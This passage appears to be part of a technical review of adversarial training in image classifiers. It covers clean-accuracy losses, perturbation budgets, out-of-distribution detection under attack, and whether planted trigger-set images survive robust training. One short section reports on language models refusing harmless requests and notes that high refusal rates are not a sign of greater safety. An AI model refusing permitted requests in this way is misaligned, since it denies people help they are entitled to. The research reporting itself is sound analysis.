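Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the published clean accuracies of 186 robust models with those of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and reports average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. The loss varies widely with the dataset and the perturbation budget, and almost disappears in some tests with very small budgets. So far, extra training data has reduced the loss more than new training methods have.

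### Robust models against ordinary ones

The 186 models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four, so AutoAttack is stricter than PGD alone. Wang and Liu tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy was 50.6% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.7% under AutoAttack.

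Papers on robust models usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary counterpart. Bunzel looked up the ordinary models' accuracies for comparison. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy was.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
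|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 17.9 |

The gaps to the best ordinary model are larger because they include more than the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate, but the wide residual networks that many robust models use reach about 95% to 96% with ordinary training. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model scores 91.0%, and the typical matched network 83.1%. Someone choosing a model for a product may care about the whole gap, but only the matched comparison is much use for estimating how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself.

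The CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points is probably too high, because *VanillaBench* seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy in some of its CIFAR-100 comparisons. About half of its matches are stand-ins, used where nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact network. Many of the most robust models use WideResNet-70-16, for which the stand-in is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The CIFAR-100 results imply that this stand-in has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure that *VanillaBench* gives for it on CIFAR-10. The related WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points over exact matches avoids this problem, but it covers only ten models.

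Smaller uncertainties affect the other averages. *VanillaBench* reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while the copy on RobustBench scores 94.8%, so the choice of baseline can change the measured loss by more than a point. The ImageNet baselines use the networks' original training recipes instead of later, better ones, which may understate the loss. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models are failed defences with robust accuracy below 1.4%, so they provide no evidence of how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Removing them would change the mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

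Training one network both ways gives a cleaner test. In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained all the parameters of an image transformer (ViT-B) with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10, from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.9% to 58.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. These losses exceed the *VanillaBench* averages for the same budget, probably in part because many RobustBench models were trained with extra or computer-generated images.

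### How the loss grows with the budget

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained two networks on three datasets with five ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the networks' clean accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
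| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 60.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 51.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 64.4 | 59.8 |

For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, and each additional 1/255 between 4/255 and 8/255 lowered it by about 1.1 points. On CIFAR-100, a budget of 1/255 lowered it by 5.6 points. The number of classes can't fully explain the difference, because Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and these networks lost much less accuracy on it. The larger network lost somewhat less accuracy than the smaller one on both CIFAR datasets but slightly more on Tiny-ImageNet.

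Training at 1/255 also gives a lot of protection against small attacks. When an attacker could change each colour value by one level, the ordinary ResNet-18 got 57.9% of CIFAR-10 images right, and the network trained at 1/255 got 86.8%. With two levels, the figures were 8.9% and 76.8%. Against attacks of eight levels, however, the network trained at 1/255 was only 20.5% accurate, compared with 43.1% for the one trained at 8/255.

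The loss becomes severe above 8/255. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of images altered to make them useless for training, reports control results for unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with clean accuracy of 86.4% after adversarial training at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 60.2% at 16/255. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar decline with N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise before the attack. Clean accuracy was 79.1% at 8/255, 69.4% at 12/255 and 61.2% at 16/255.

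At large perturbation budgets, high clean accuracy can be a sign that adversarial training has failed. MultiGrad, another fast method in the same comparison, averaged 74.9% clean accuracy at 16/255. This was well above N-FGSM's clean accuracy, but MultiGrad's robust accuracy was zero, compared with 29.2% for N-FGSM.

Training with a larger perturbation budget than the test budget can also lower clean accuracy substantially while barely improving robust accuracy. Wang and Liu examined this with ReBAT, a method that averages a network's parameters over the course of training. An optional step raises the training budget, for example to 10/255, after the first cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, at the point in training with the best accuracy against PGD, this step lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 50.9%. At the end of training, it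 lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

### One network for several budgets

Because each budget gives a different balance, Hou and Liu built a network that takes the budget as a second input. A small component converts the budget into a scaling factor and an offset for each channel of the intermediate representations, and the rest of the network is the same for every budget. This component increased the number of parameters by 4.6%. They trained the network on a mixture of budgets from zero to 8/255, with extra weight on zero.

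On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this network reached 93.9% clean accuracy with its second input set to zero, but only 11.7% accuracy under the 8/255 attack. With the input set to 8/255, it reached 87.4% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy. An owner who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked has to pick one setting, so the fair comparison with standard training at 8/255 uses the network's 8/255 setting. The network still does better on both measures, since standard training reached 84.1% clean accuracy and 43.1% robust accuracy.

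The method did worse on Tiny-ImageNet. With the larger network, it kept 68.5% clean accuracy at the zero setting. However, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8% even at the matching setting, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at 8/255.

### Small budgets and gains in accuracy

With a budget of 1/255, the ResNet-18 in Hou and Liu's experiments lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, while its accuracy under an attack of the same size rose from 35.3% to 53.0%. They also trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic, using an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Its clean accuracy was 94.2% with ordinary training, 94.5% at a moderate attack strength and 93.1% at the highest. The 0.3-point gain could easily be chance, but it fits the other evidence that weak adversarial training reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

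A larger gain comes from sound recordings. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) compared ordinary and adversarial training for networks that identify birds by their calls. For one network, adversarial training with a medium budget raised the average precision across species on unperturbed audio from 0.47 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured this on the same validation recordings they used to compare budgets, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

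The bird networks were tested on recordings that differed from their training data, and smoothing may help more there than on a test set that closely resembles the training set. Results on corrupted photographs partly support this idea. In the sparse fine-tuning study, Wang and colleagues tested their transformer on CIFAR-10 images with heavy blur, noise and similar corruption. Adversarial training at 8/255 still reduced accuracy on these images, from 77.0% to 69.6%, but this loss of 7.4 points was smaller than the 11.2 points lost on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the loss was 11.2 points on corrupted images and 22.0 points on clean ones.

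Some tests are too easy to show any loss of clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, all four networks for handwritten digits had a clean accuracy above 99.4%, with or without adversarial training. Results on digits are therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy adversarial training loses on photographs.

### More data, real or generated

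The most effective way to reduce the loss has been to train on more images. RobustBench lists two versions of a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, one trained with extra images and one without. On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. On CIFAR-100, the same team's clean accuracy rose from 60.9% to 69.2% with extra images, and its robust accuracy from 30.0% to 36.9%. Both measures improved, as one would expect if a shortage of data causes part of the loss.

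The additional labelled images can come from a generative model trained on the original dataset, and most of the leading CIFAR-10 models now use generated images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained adversarially with 20 million of them has 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard has 94.8% clean accuracy, so the remaining loss is 2.4 percentage points.

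The largest network from the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which used 300 million generated images, ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. The runner-up adds a filtering step to a similar network and has 93.6% clean accuracy and 73.1% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to the filter found more errors, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest reliable figure. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024.

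Progress on harder datasets has been slower. The leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. The most robust ImageNet model Bunzel lists is a transformer with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Bunzel's yearly figures also show a narrowing gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models on ImageNet. The average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

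### Adjusting the objective

Lowering the weight β in TRADES raises clean accuracy but can greatly reduce robustness. In Hou and Liu's tests on CIFAR-10, a weight of 2 gave 81.9% clean accuracy and 41.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. A weight of 0.2 raised clean accuracy to 91.5% but lowered robust accuracy to 3.3%. Standard adversarial training with the budget reduced to 2/255 had almost the same clean accuracy, 91.1%, and 28.7% robust accuracy against the same 8/255 attack.

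At the common weight of 6, TRADES can also reduce clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does. With TRADES, Wang and Liu's ResNet-18 scored about 3 points lower on clean data than with standard adversarial training, but 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack. For the transformer in the sparse fine-tuning study, TRADES gave slightly higher accuracy on both measures. Its effect evidently depends on the network and the training recipe as well as the weight.

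*Robust Alignment* uses much smaller perturbations for images very close to the decision boundary, because Wang and colleagues had found that these images contribute almost nothing to robustness. It also adds a consistency term based on two altered copies of each image, such as a shifted one and a mirrored one. The method attacks both copies, blends the results and trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to the average of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. If the network gives the first copy a 90% chance of being a cat and the second 70%, an equal blend of their attacked versions should get 80%.

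The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. For a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy hardly changed, at 87.5%, and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Adding the method to ReBAT raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. These networks were trained without additional data, and their clean accuracy is still about ten points below that of normally trained networks.

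### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Another approach is to pair a robust network with an ordinary one, which is more accurate. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities, for example with a weight of 0.6 on the robust network and 0.4 on the ordinary one.

- **A clean photograph of a cat.** The robust network is unsure and leans the wrong way, with 40% for cat and 45% for dog. The ordinary network gives 95% for cat and 3% for dog. The average is 62% for cat and 28% for dog, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake.
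- **An attacked photograph of a cat.** The attack fools the ordinary network completely, and it gives 100% for dog. The robust network still gives 85% for cat and 10% for dog. The average is 51% for cat and 46% for dog, so the prediction stays correct.

The mixture works well if the robust network has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, increases this difference by transforming the robust network's outputs before mixing them, without further training. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. A single WideResNet-70-16, the same architecture as the robust network in the mixture, has 93.3% and 70.7% when trained with the same number of generated images.

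The benefit is much larger on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS reaches 83.1% clean accuracy, 7.9 points above the leading single network. Its robust accuracy is 41.8%, 0.9 points below that network's. An earlier mixture, Adaptive Smoothing, uses an additional small network to set the weights for each image. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is higher, at 85.2%, but its robust accuracy is lower, at 38.7%. Both methods run two large networks for every prediction, and the robust network is no more accurate on its own than before.

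### Refusals in language models

In language models, the nearest equivalent to lost clean accuracy is the refusal of harmless requests, which can result from training a model to refuse harmful ones. Studies of this effect cover safety training in general and do not isolate adversarial training. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03), so frequent refusals are not a reliable sign of a safer model. However, the models differ in many other ways, and stricter training could still make any one of them refuse more requests of both kinds. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute the unnecessary refusals to harmless wording that often accompanies harmful requests in the training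 data, which a model learns to treat as a reason to refuse. When they accounted for this wording during safety training, their models answered more harmless requests for a given level of protection against attacks.

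## How robust models represent inputs from outside the training distribution

A classifier's best response to an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is to flag it as unfamiliar. Clean accuracy does not measure this ability. In the most direct comparison of ordinary and robust networks, adversarial training made unperturbed OOD images harder to detect as OOD and gave only weak protection against attacks on the detector. Adding attacked OOD examples to the training data improved both results on CIFAR-10.

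### How detectors score an input

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Many detectors work with an existing classifier. The simplest ones use its confidence, treating an image as probably familiar if the highest class probability is 97% and as suspect if it is 30%. Others use the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class gets 100% and highest when every class gets the same share.

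Other detectors use the classifier's internal representations. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation lies from the average for a class, relative to how much that class varies in each direction. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a representation to that of the k-th closest training image.

The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input (one from the main task). Suppose three in-distribution animal photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD traffic signs score 0.5 and 0.7. The sign has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. An attacker can push the AUROC to 0% by making every OOD input score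 lower than every in-distribution one.

### Smooth near the data, confident far from it

Because adversarial training searches only near its training images, it places no direct requirement on the model's output for distant inputs.

A smooth model can also be overconfident on inputs far from its training data. Suppose two classes lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and a logistic classifier computes the score 2x. At x = 1 it assigns the correct class a probability of 88%, and an attacker who can move x by up to 0.5 can lower that only to 73%. At x = 10, its confidence exceeds 99.9999%. The slope of the score is the same everywhere, but the score keeps growing with distance, so a confidence-based detector would rate this input as more likely to be in-distribution than the training data.

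Adversarial training can still affect distant inputs indirectly, because the same parameters compute the output for every input. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) cites earlier evidence that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar classes. If so, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training should make detection worse. Two of the paper's robust CIFAR-10 networks, both trained without OOD examples, fit this pattern. A TRADES network had 80.6% clean accuracy and an average AUROC of 71.9%, while a network trained with Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper examples had 83.6% and 76.3%.

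### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks compared

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) tested this directly in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. They applied three scores to ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, neither of which had seen OOD examples. The scores were the highest class probability, the Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax, which recalibrates the class probabilities. The attack used 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 to raise the scores of in-distribution images and lower those of OOD images. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the three scores.

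| Main dataset and OOD dataset | Ordinary, clean | Adversarial, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 81.0 | 1.4 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 95.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 87.9 | 77.2 | 2.8 | 18.0 |

Adversarial training lowered the clean AUROC in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average drop across all twelve was about seven points. It raised the AUROC under attack in every comparison, but the best result was 27.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Protecting a network's class predictions therefore does not protect a detector built on it.

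*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports more mixed results for distance-based detectors. Its networks learn representations designed for detection, and the score is the distance to the k-th nearest training image. Adversarial training tends to make the loss change sharply with the parameters, so the full method also uses an optimiser that favours parameters around which the loss stays low.

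Without that optimiser, adversarial training had opposite effects on two CIFAR-10 networks. One network placed its representations on a sphere, and its average clean AUROC rose from 88.4% to 94.1%. The other combined a sphere with hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to hierarchies, and its AUROC fell from 96.1% to 94.9%. At a practical threshold, where the true positive rate is 95%, the second network's false positive rate changed more, rising from 21.6% to 30.3%. Adversarial training can evidently improve a weak detector, but the network with the best clean result in this comparison was trained without it.

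Li and colleagues also report high AUROCs under attack, including 94.7% for their full method on CIFAR-10, but their attacks seem to target the predicted class instead of the OOD score. On CIFAR-100, the full method's AUROC rose from 87.3% on clean images to 88.1% under PGD, whereas an attack aimed at the score should not improve detection. These figures measure how well the detector works on ordinary adversarial examples, which is an easier test than the one in the table.

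### A two-dimensional example

An attacker can alter a familiar input so that the system rejects it as unfamiliar, or alter an unfamiliar input so that the system accepts it as familiar. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a small example to show that protecting a system against one of these attacks does not protect it against the other.

The data lie in four squares in a plane, each three units wide. Class 0 occupies the square with x from 0 to 3 and y from 1.5 to 4.5, and class 1 the square with x from −3 to 0 and y from −4.5 to −1.5. The out-of-distribution examples fill one square at the upper left, with x from −7 to −4 and y from 4 to 7, and one at the lower right, with x from 4 to 7 and y from −7 to −4. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1.5.

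A perfect solution exists. An attack can move class 0 points as far left as x = −1.5 and points from the upper-left OOD square as far right as x = −2.5. This leaves a gap one unit wide for the detector's boundary, with a matching gap on the other side. The regions that points from the two classes can occupy under attack touch at y = 0 but do not overlap.

The researchers trained four small networks on points from all four squares. Every network learned to classify the two classes and to give equal probabilities to both classes on OOD examples. The detector flagged any point where the highest probability was below 90%. The networks differed only in which points the training attacked:

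- **No attacks.** The network classified and detected all the unperturbed points correctly, but attacks could push points across both the class boundary and the detection boundary.
- **Attacks on the two classes.** The network kept the correct class throughout the region that each class could reach, but some perturbed OOD points passed as familiar.
- **Attacks on the OOD examples.** The network recognised perturbed OOD points, but attacks on the two classes still succeeded.
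- **Attacks on both.** The network classified and detected every allowed perturbation correctly.

The second network failed even though its training data included the OOD squares, because its objective did not require the output to stay the same near them.

### Adding OOD examples to the objective

The full HALO method applies the same idea to images. It minimises the TRADES loss on the main data plus a second loss on a separate set of OOD examples. Leaving out a helper term that limits excessive margins, the objective is:

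mean over main data of { L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) } + η · mean over OOD examples of { KL( f(x) ‖ u ) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) }

Here u gives every class the same probability (10% each for CIFAR-10), x′ is the worst point in the ball around x, and η sets the weight of the OOD examples. The term with u pushes the network's predictions on those examples towards complete uncertainty. A model owner who plants a trigger set does the opposite by giving each OOD image a definite label.

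Both halves of the objective use the same KL attack, which searches for the point where the network's prediction changes most. The network is confident on a CIFAR-10 image, so this is usually a point where it becomes unsure. On an OOD example the network is already unsure, so the attack searches for a point where it becomes confident. Training against both makes the score stable in both directions, and the OOD half covers regions that standard adversarial training never searches.

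Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several methods using CIFAR-10 as the main dataset and six OOD datasets, including textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. The OOD training examples came from a separate set of small photographs. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the six datasets, under attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10 images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
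|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD examples, no attacks | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| OOD examples, attacks on those only (ATOM) | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES, no OOD examples | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM behaved like the third network in the two-dimensional example, in that it was much more robust to attacks on OOD images than on CIFAR-10 images. TRADES gave some protection against attacks on OOD images without training on any, which is better than that example would suggest. Its clean AUROC was the lowest of the four, but comparing it with the ordinary network does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary network, unlike TRADES, was trained on OOD examples.

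A separate experiment tested the contribution of the OOD examples by adding the OOD loss to TRADES, with the same β and no helper term. The average clean AUROC rose from 71.9% to 90.2%, and the AUROC with both in-distribution and OOD images attacked rose from 46.3% to 58.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 80.6% to 83.4%, while robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 47.1%. The helper term added only about two more points to each AUROC.

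The benefit depends on how well training on one set of OOD images generalises to others. HALO's clean AUROC was 96.1% on textures but 83.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. Harder tasks limit the benefit further. With CIFAR-100 as the main dataset, HALO's average clean AUROC was 77.2%, compared with 69.5% for TRADES, but both methods scored only 30.0% when the attacker altered both in-distribution and OOD images. Training on 25 of the 100 classes helped only modestly, so the number of classes does not seem to be the main obstacle.

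Mirzaei and Mathis avoid collecting OOD images. They adversarially train a classifier on the main data, fit a normal distribution to each class's representations and draw artificial OOD vectors from the low-probability regions of these distributions. A second network then learns to distinguish the artificial vectors from the real ones. This network moves each vector along a path towards a resting point, and extra terms in its loss encourage a slightly disturbed vector to return to the same point.

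With CIFAR-10 as the main dataset and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, this method had an AUROC of 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% under attack. With an ordinary classifier instead of the adversarially trained one, the figures were 90.1% and 56.7%. Across six pairs of datasets, adversarial training of the classifier lowered the AUROC on clean images by 0.3 to 3.6 points and raised the AUROC under attack by 23 to 35 points. Robust representations are therefore a useful basis for a detector, but they are not enough by themselves. Removing the stability terms while keeping the robust classifier and the artificial vectors reduced the AUROC under attack to 17.6%.

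Absolute figures in these two papers are hard to compare. Both tested ALOE, an older method that attacks the main data and the OOD examples during training, on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. When both kinds of image were attacked, its AUROC was 31.9% in one paper and 16.1% in the other. A 2020 method by Augustin, Meinke and Hein used the same objective as ALOE, but with an ℓ2 budget instead of an ℓ∞ one.

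Robust networks may also arrange their representations differently from ordinary ones. On ordinary networks, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance does better than the simple confidence score, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the reverse when they paired HALO with seven scores. The variant had a clean AUROC of 83.2%, compared with 89.9% for the confidence score. They suggest that structural differences between the two kinds of network may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that HALO directly trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on OOD examples, which favours scores based on confidence. In Mirzaei and Mathis's adversarially trained classifiers, which had no such training, the Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence on all four pairs of datasets.

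### Planted images in the final layer

An OOD image in a trigger set differs from the test images above because the network has learned a label for it. Szyller and Asokan wrote that earlier work had shown trigger sets to be "indistinguishable" from ordinary training data in a network's final layer, and they used this to argue that planted images might weaken robustness. The earlier work was *DAWN*, in which Szyller and colleagues tested whether a thief could find the trigger images and delete them before training a copy. The test had four steps:

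1. Train a network on a dataset that includes 250 trigger images with wrong labels.
2. Record each training image's representation in the last hidden layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores.
3. Reduce each representation to three numbers with independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals.
4. Divide the images into two clusters. If the trigger images stand apart, the smaller cluster should contain them.

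Across six networks, the smaller clusters held on average 26.4% of the training images and 26.8% of the trigger images (67 of 250). A thief who deleted those clusters would therefore remove about as many trigger images as by deleting the same number of images at random. The results varied widely between networks. In a small network for traffic signs, the smaller clusters held 5.9% of the training images but 23.6% of the trigger images, four times the share expected by chance. In a small CIFAR-10 network, they held 9.4% of the training images but only 1.2% of the trigger images.

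The result shows that one detection method fails, but it does not show that the representations are indistinguishable. The method uses only three numbers per image, which can leave out much of the information, so a classifier trained on the full representations might still separate the two groups.

The type of trigger image is a bigger problem for Szyller and Asokan's argument. The trigger images in *DAWN* were ordinary images from the training data with wrong labels, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "truck". Szyller and colleagues thought the clustering failed because the network had to learn a separate exception for each image, so the exceptions were scattered among the correctly labelled images. They contrasted this with trigger sets from a single source far from the training data, for which a network might learn one shared response. Szyller and Asokan's own trigger sets were of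 the second type, with traffic signs planted in CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing planted among handwritten digits.

The OOD detection results also suggest that such images would stand out. In Li and colleagues' two-geometry network, distances between representations separated OOD images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of about 95%, even after adversarial training. But planting might change this. For the output layer to label a stop sign "frog", the sign's representation must be on the "frog" side of the layer's boundary. Learning the label may move the representation closer to those of real frogs, or it could end up on that side but far from all of them. The clustering test used neither OOD trigger images nor adversarial training, so it doesn't show which would happen in a robust network.

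## Which unusual training examples survive adversarial training

An owner who plants a stop sign labelled "frog" needs the network to learn that label and keep it. Under adversarial training, the network can still fit the label if the sign lies more than twice the perturbation budget from every training image with a different label. Most photographs easily meet this condition at standard budgets, so whether the label survives usually depends on the training procedure. Patterns that many training images share, such as backdoor triggers, behave differently from single planted images, and distance alone is a poor predictor of whether they survive.

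### The 2ε condition

Let x be a planted image and z a training image with a different label. A model is robust at either image if it gives that image's training label to every input within ε of it. A model can be robust at both only if x and z are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the image halfway between them would lie within ε of both and need two labels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses the same argument to show that examples of different classes must lie far apart wherever a robust classifier exists.

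Conversely, if every pair of differently labelled training images is more than 2ε apart, the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues is robust at every training image, including the planted ones.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of eight levels, the balls around x and z don't overlap if at least one colour value differs by more than 16 levels. For example, if that value is 100 in x and 120 in z, an attacker can only move it to between 92 and 108 in x and between 112 and 128 in z. If no value differs by more than 12 levels, the balls overlap, because the image halfway between x and z is within six levels of both.

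An ownership check doesn't require the model to be robust around the planted image, because the owner queries only that image and not perturbed copies of it. The table shows how much the planted label harms the model at different distances.

| Distance to the nearest image with another label | Planted label at the image itself | Planted label throughout its ball |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2ε | no cost | no cost |
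| Between ε and 2ε | no cost | robustness at the neighbour |
| Less than ε | robustness at the neighbour | robustness at the neighbour |

When a planted example lies between ε and 2ε from a neighbour with a different label, plain adversarial training does not reward learning the planted label. It penalises only the worst point in the ε-ball around the example. If the model gives that point the neighbour's label, the loss is the same whether or not the model gives the centre the planted label. TRADES rewards the planted label at the centre because it includes the loss on the clean image, and training on the unperturbed planted images does the same.

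### What a conflict costs

If balls around examples from different classes overlap, no classifier can be correct everywhere in them. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, calculated that for two classes that do not themselves overlap, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach at budget ε equals the smallest share of the data one would have to delete to leave the classes 2ε apart.

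In the earlier example of ten points on a line, the best point to delete once ε exceeds 0.5 is the odd one at 9, so the lowest risk at the larger budgets was 10%. When an example is planted inside a dense class, giving it up adds less to the risk than giving up its many neighbours.

Networks train with cross-entropy, which lets them compromise between conflicting examples. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) drew a "conflict graph" that joins two differently labelled examples whenever their perturbation balls overlap. Because the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1 at any shared point, the worst-case probabilities that a model gives to the two correct labels cannot add up to more than 1.

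Suppose a planted example conflicts with k neighbours, all from one class and with no other conflicts. If the planted label has a worst-case probability of q, each neighbour's label can have at most 1 − q, and the total loss is

−log q − k · log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 1/(k + 1).

| Conflicting neighbours | Worst-case probability of the planted label | Loss on the planted example | Loss on each neighbour | Total loss |
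|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 3.25 |
| 99 | 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 5.60 |

A distant pocket adds nothing to the loss, while a pocket with 99 conflicting neighbours almost entirely disappears. An owner could raise q by showing the planted image more often. With ten appearances in each pass over the data, the best q against nine neighbours rises from 10% to 53%. The model then predicts the planted label at the shared points, so it is no longer robust at any of the nine neighbours.

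Planted images can also conflict with each other. Two similar photographs of a stop sign, one labelled "frog" and the other "horse", must be more than 2ε apart for both to survive. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the conflict graph to several classes. If the ε-balls around three differently labelled signs share a common point, the worst-case probabilities of classifying each sign as its label add up to at most 1, so they average at most one third. If the balls overlapped only in pairs, each probability could be one half. Under an ℓ∞ budget the balls are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point, so the one-third limit applies.

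### How much room real photographs leave

Conflicts are rare in photographs. Yang and colleagues found that the nearest differently labelled image to a CIFAR-10 training image was on average 0.479 of the pixel range away, or about 122 levels out of 255. They then gave every image a random label, so most images had a different label from similar images of the same kind. The average distance hardly changed, at 0.476, but the smallest fell from 0.212 to 0.125, or about 32 levels.

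In pixel space, a photograph of a cat mislabelled "truck" usually differs from the nearest image with another label by about 120 levels in at least one colour value, while a perturbation budget of eight levels requires a difference of just over 16. Even with completely random labels, a robust classifier can exist for CIFAR-10 up to a budget of almost 16/255.

Near-duplicates are the exception because they can be given conflicting labels. When labels were assigned at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was 0.012, or about three pixel intensity levels, in the house-number dataset SVHN, and zero in Restricted ImageNet, where some photographs appear more than once. A model owner can avoid such conflicts by checking how far each planted image is from the training data and from the rest of the trigger set.

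### Training on random labels

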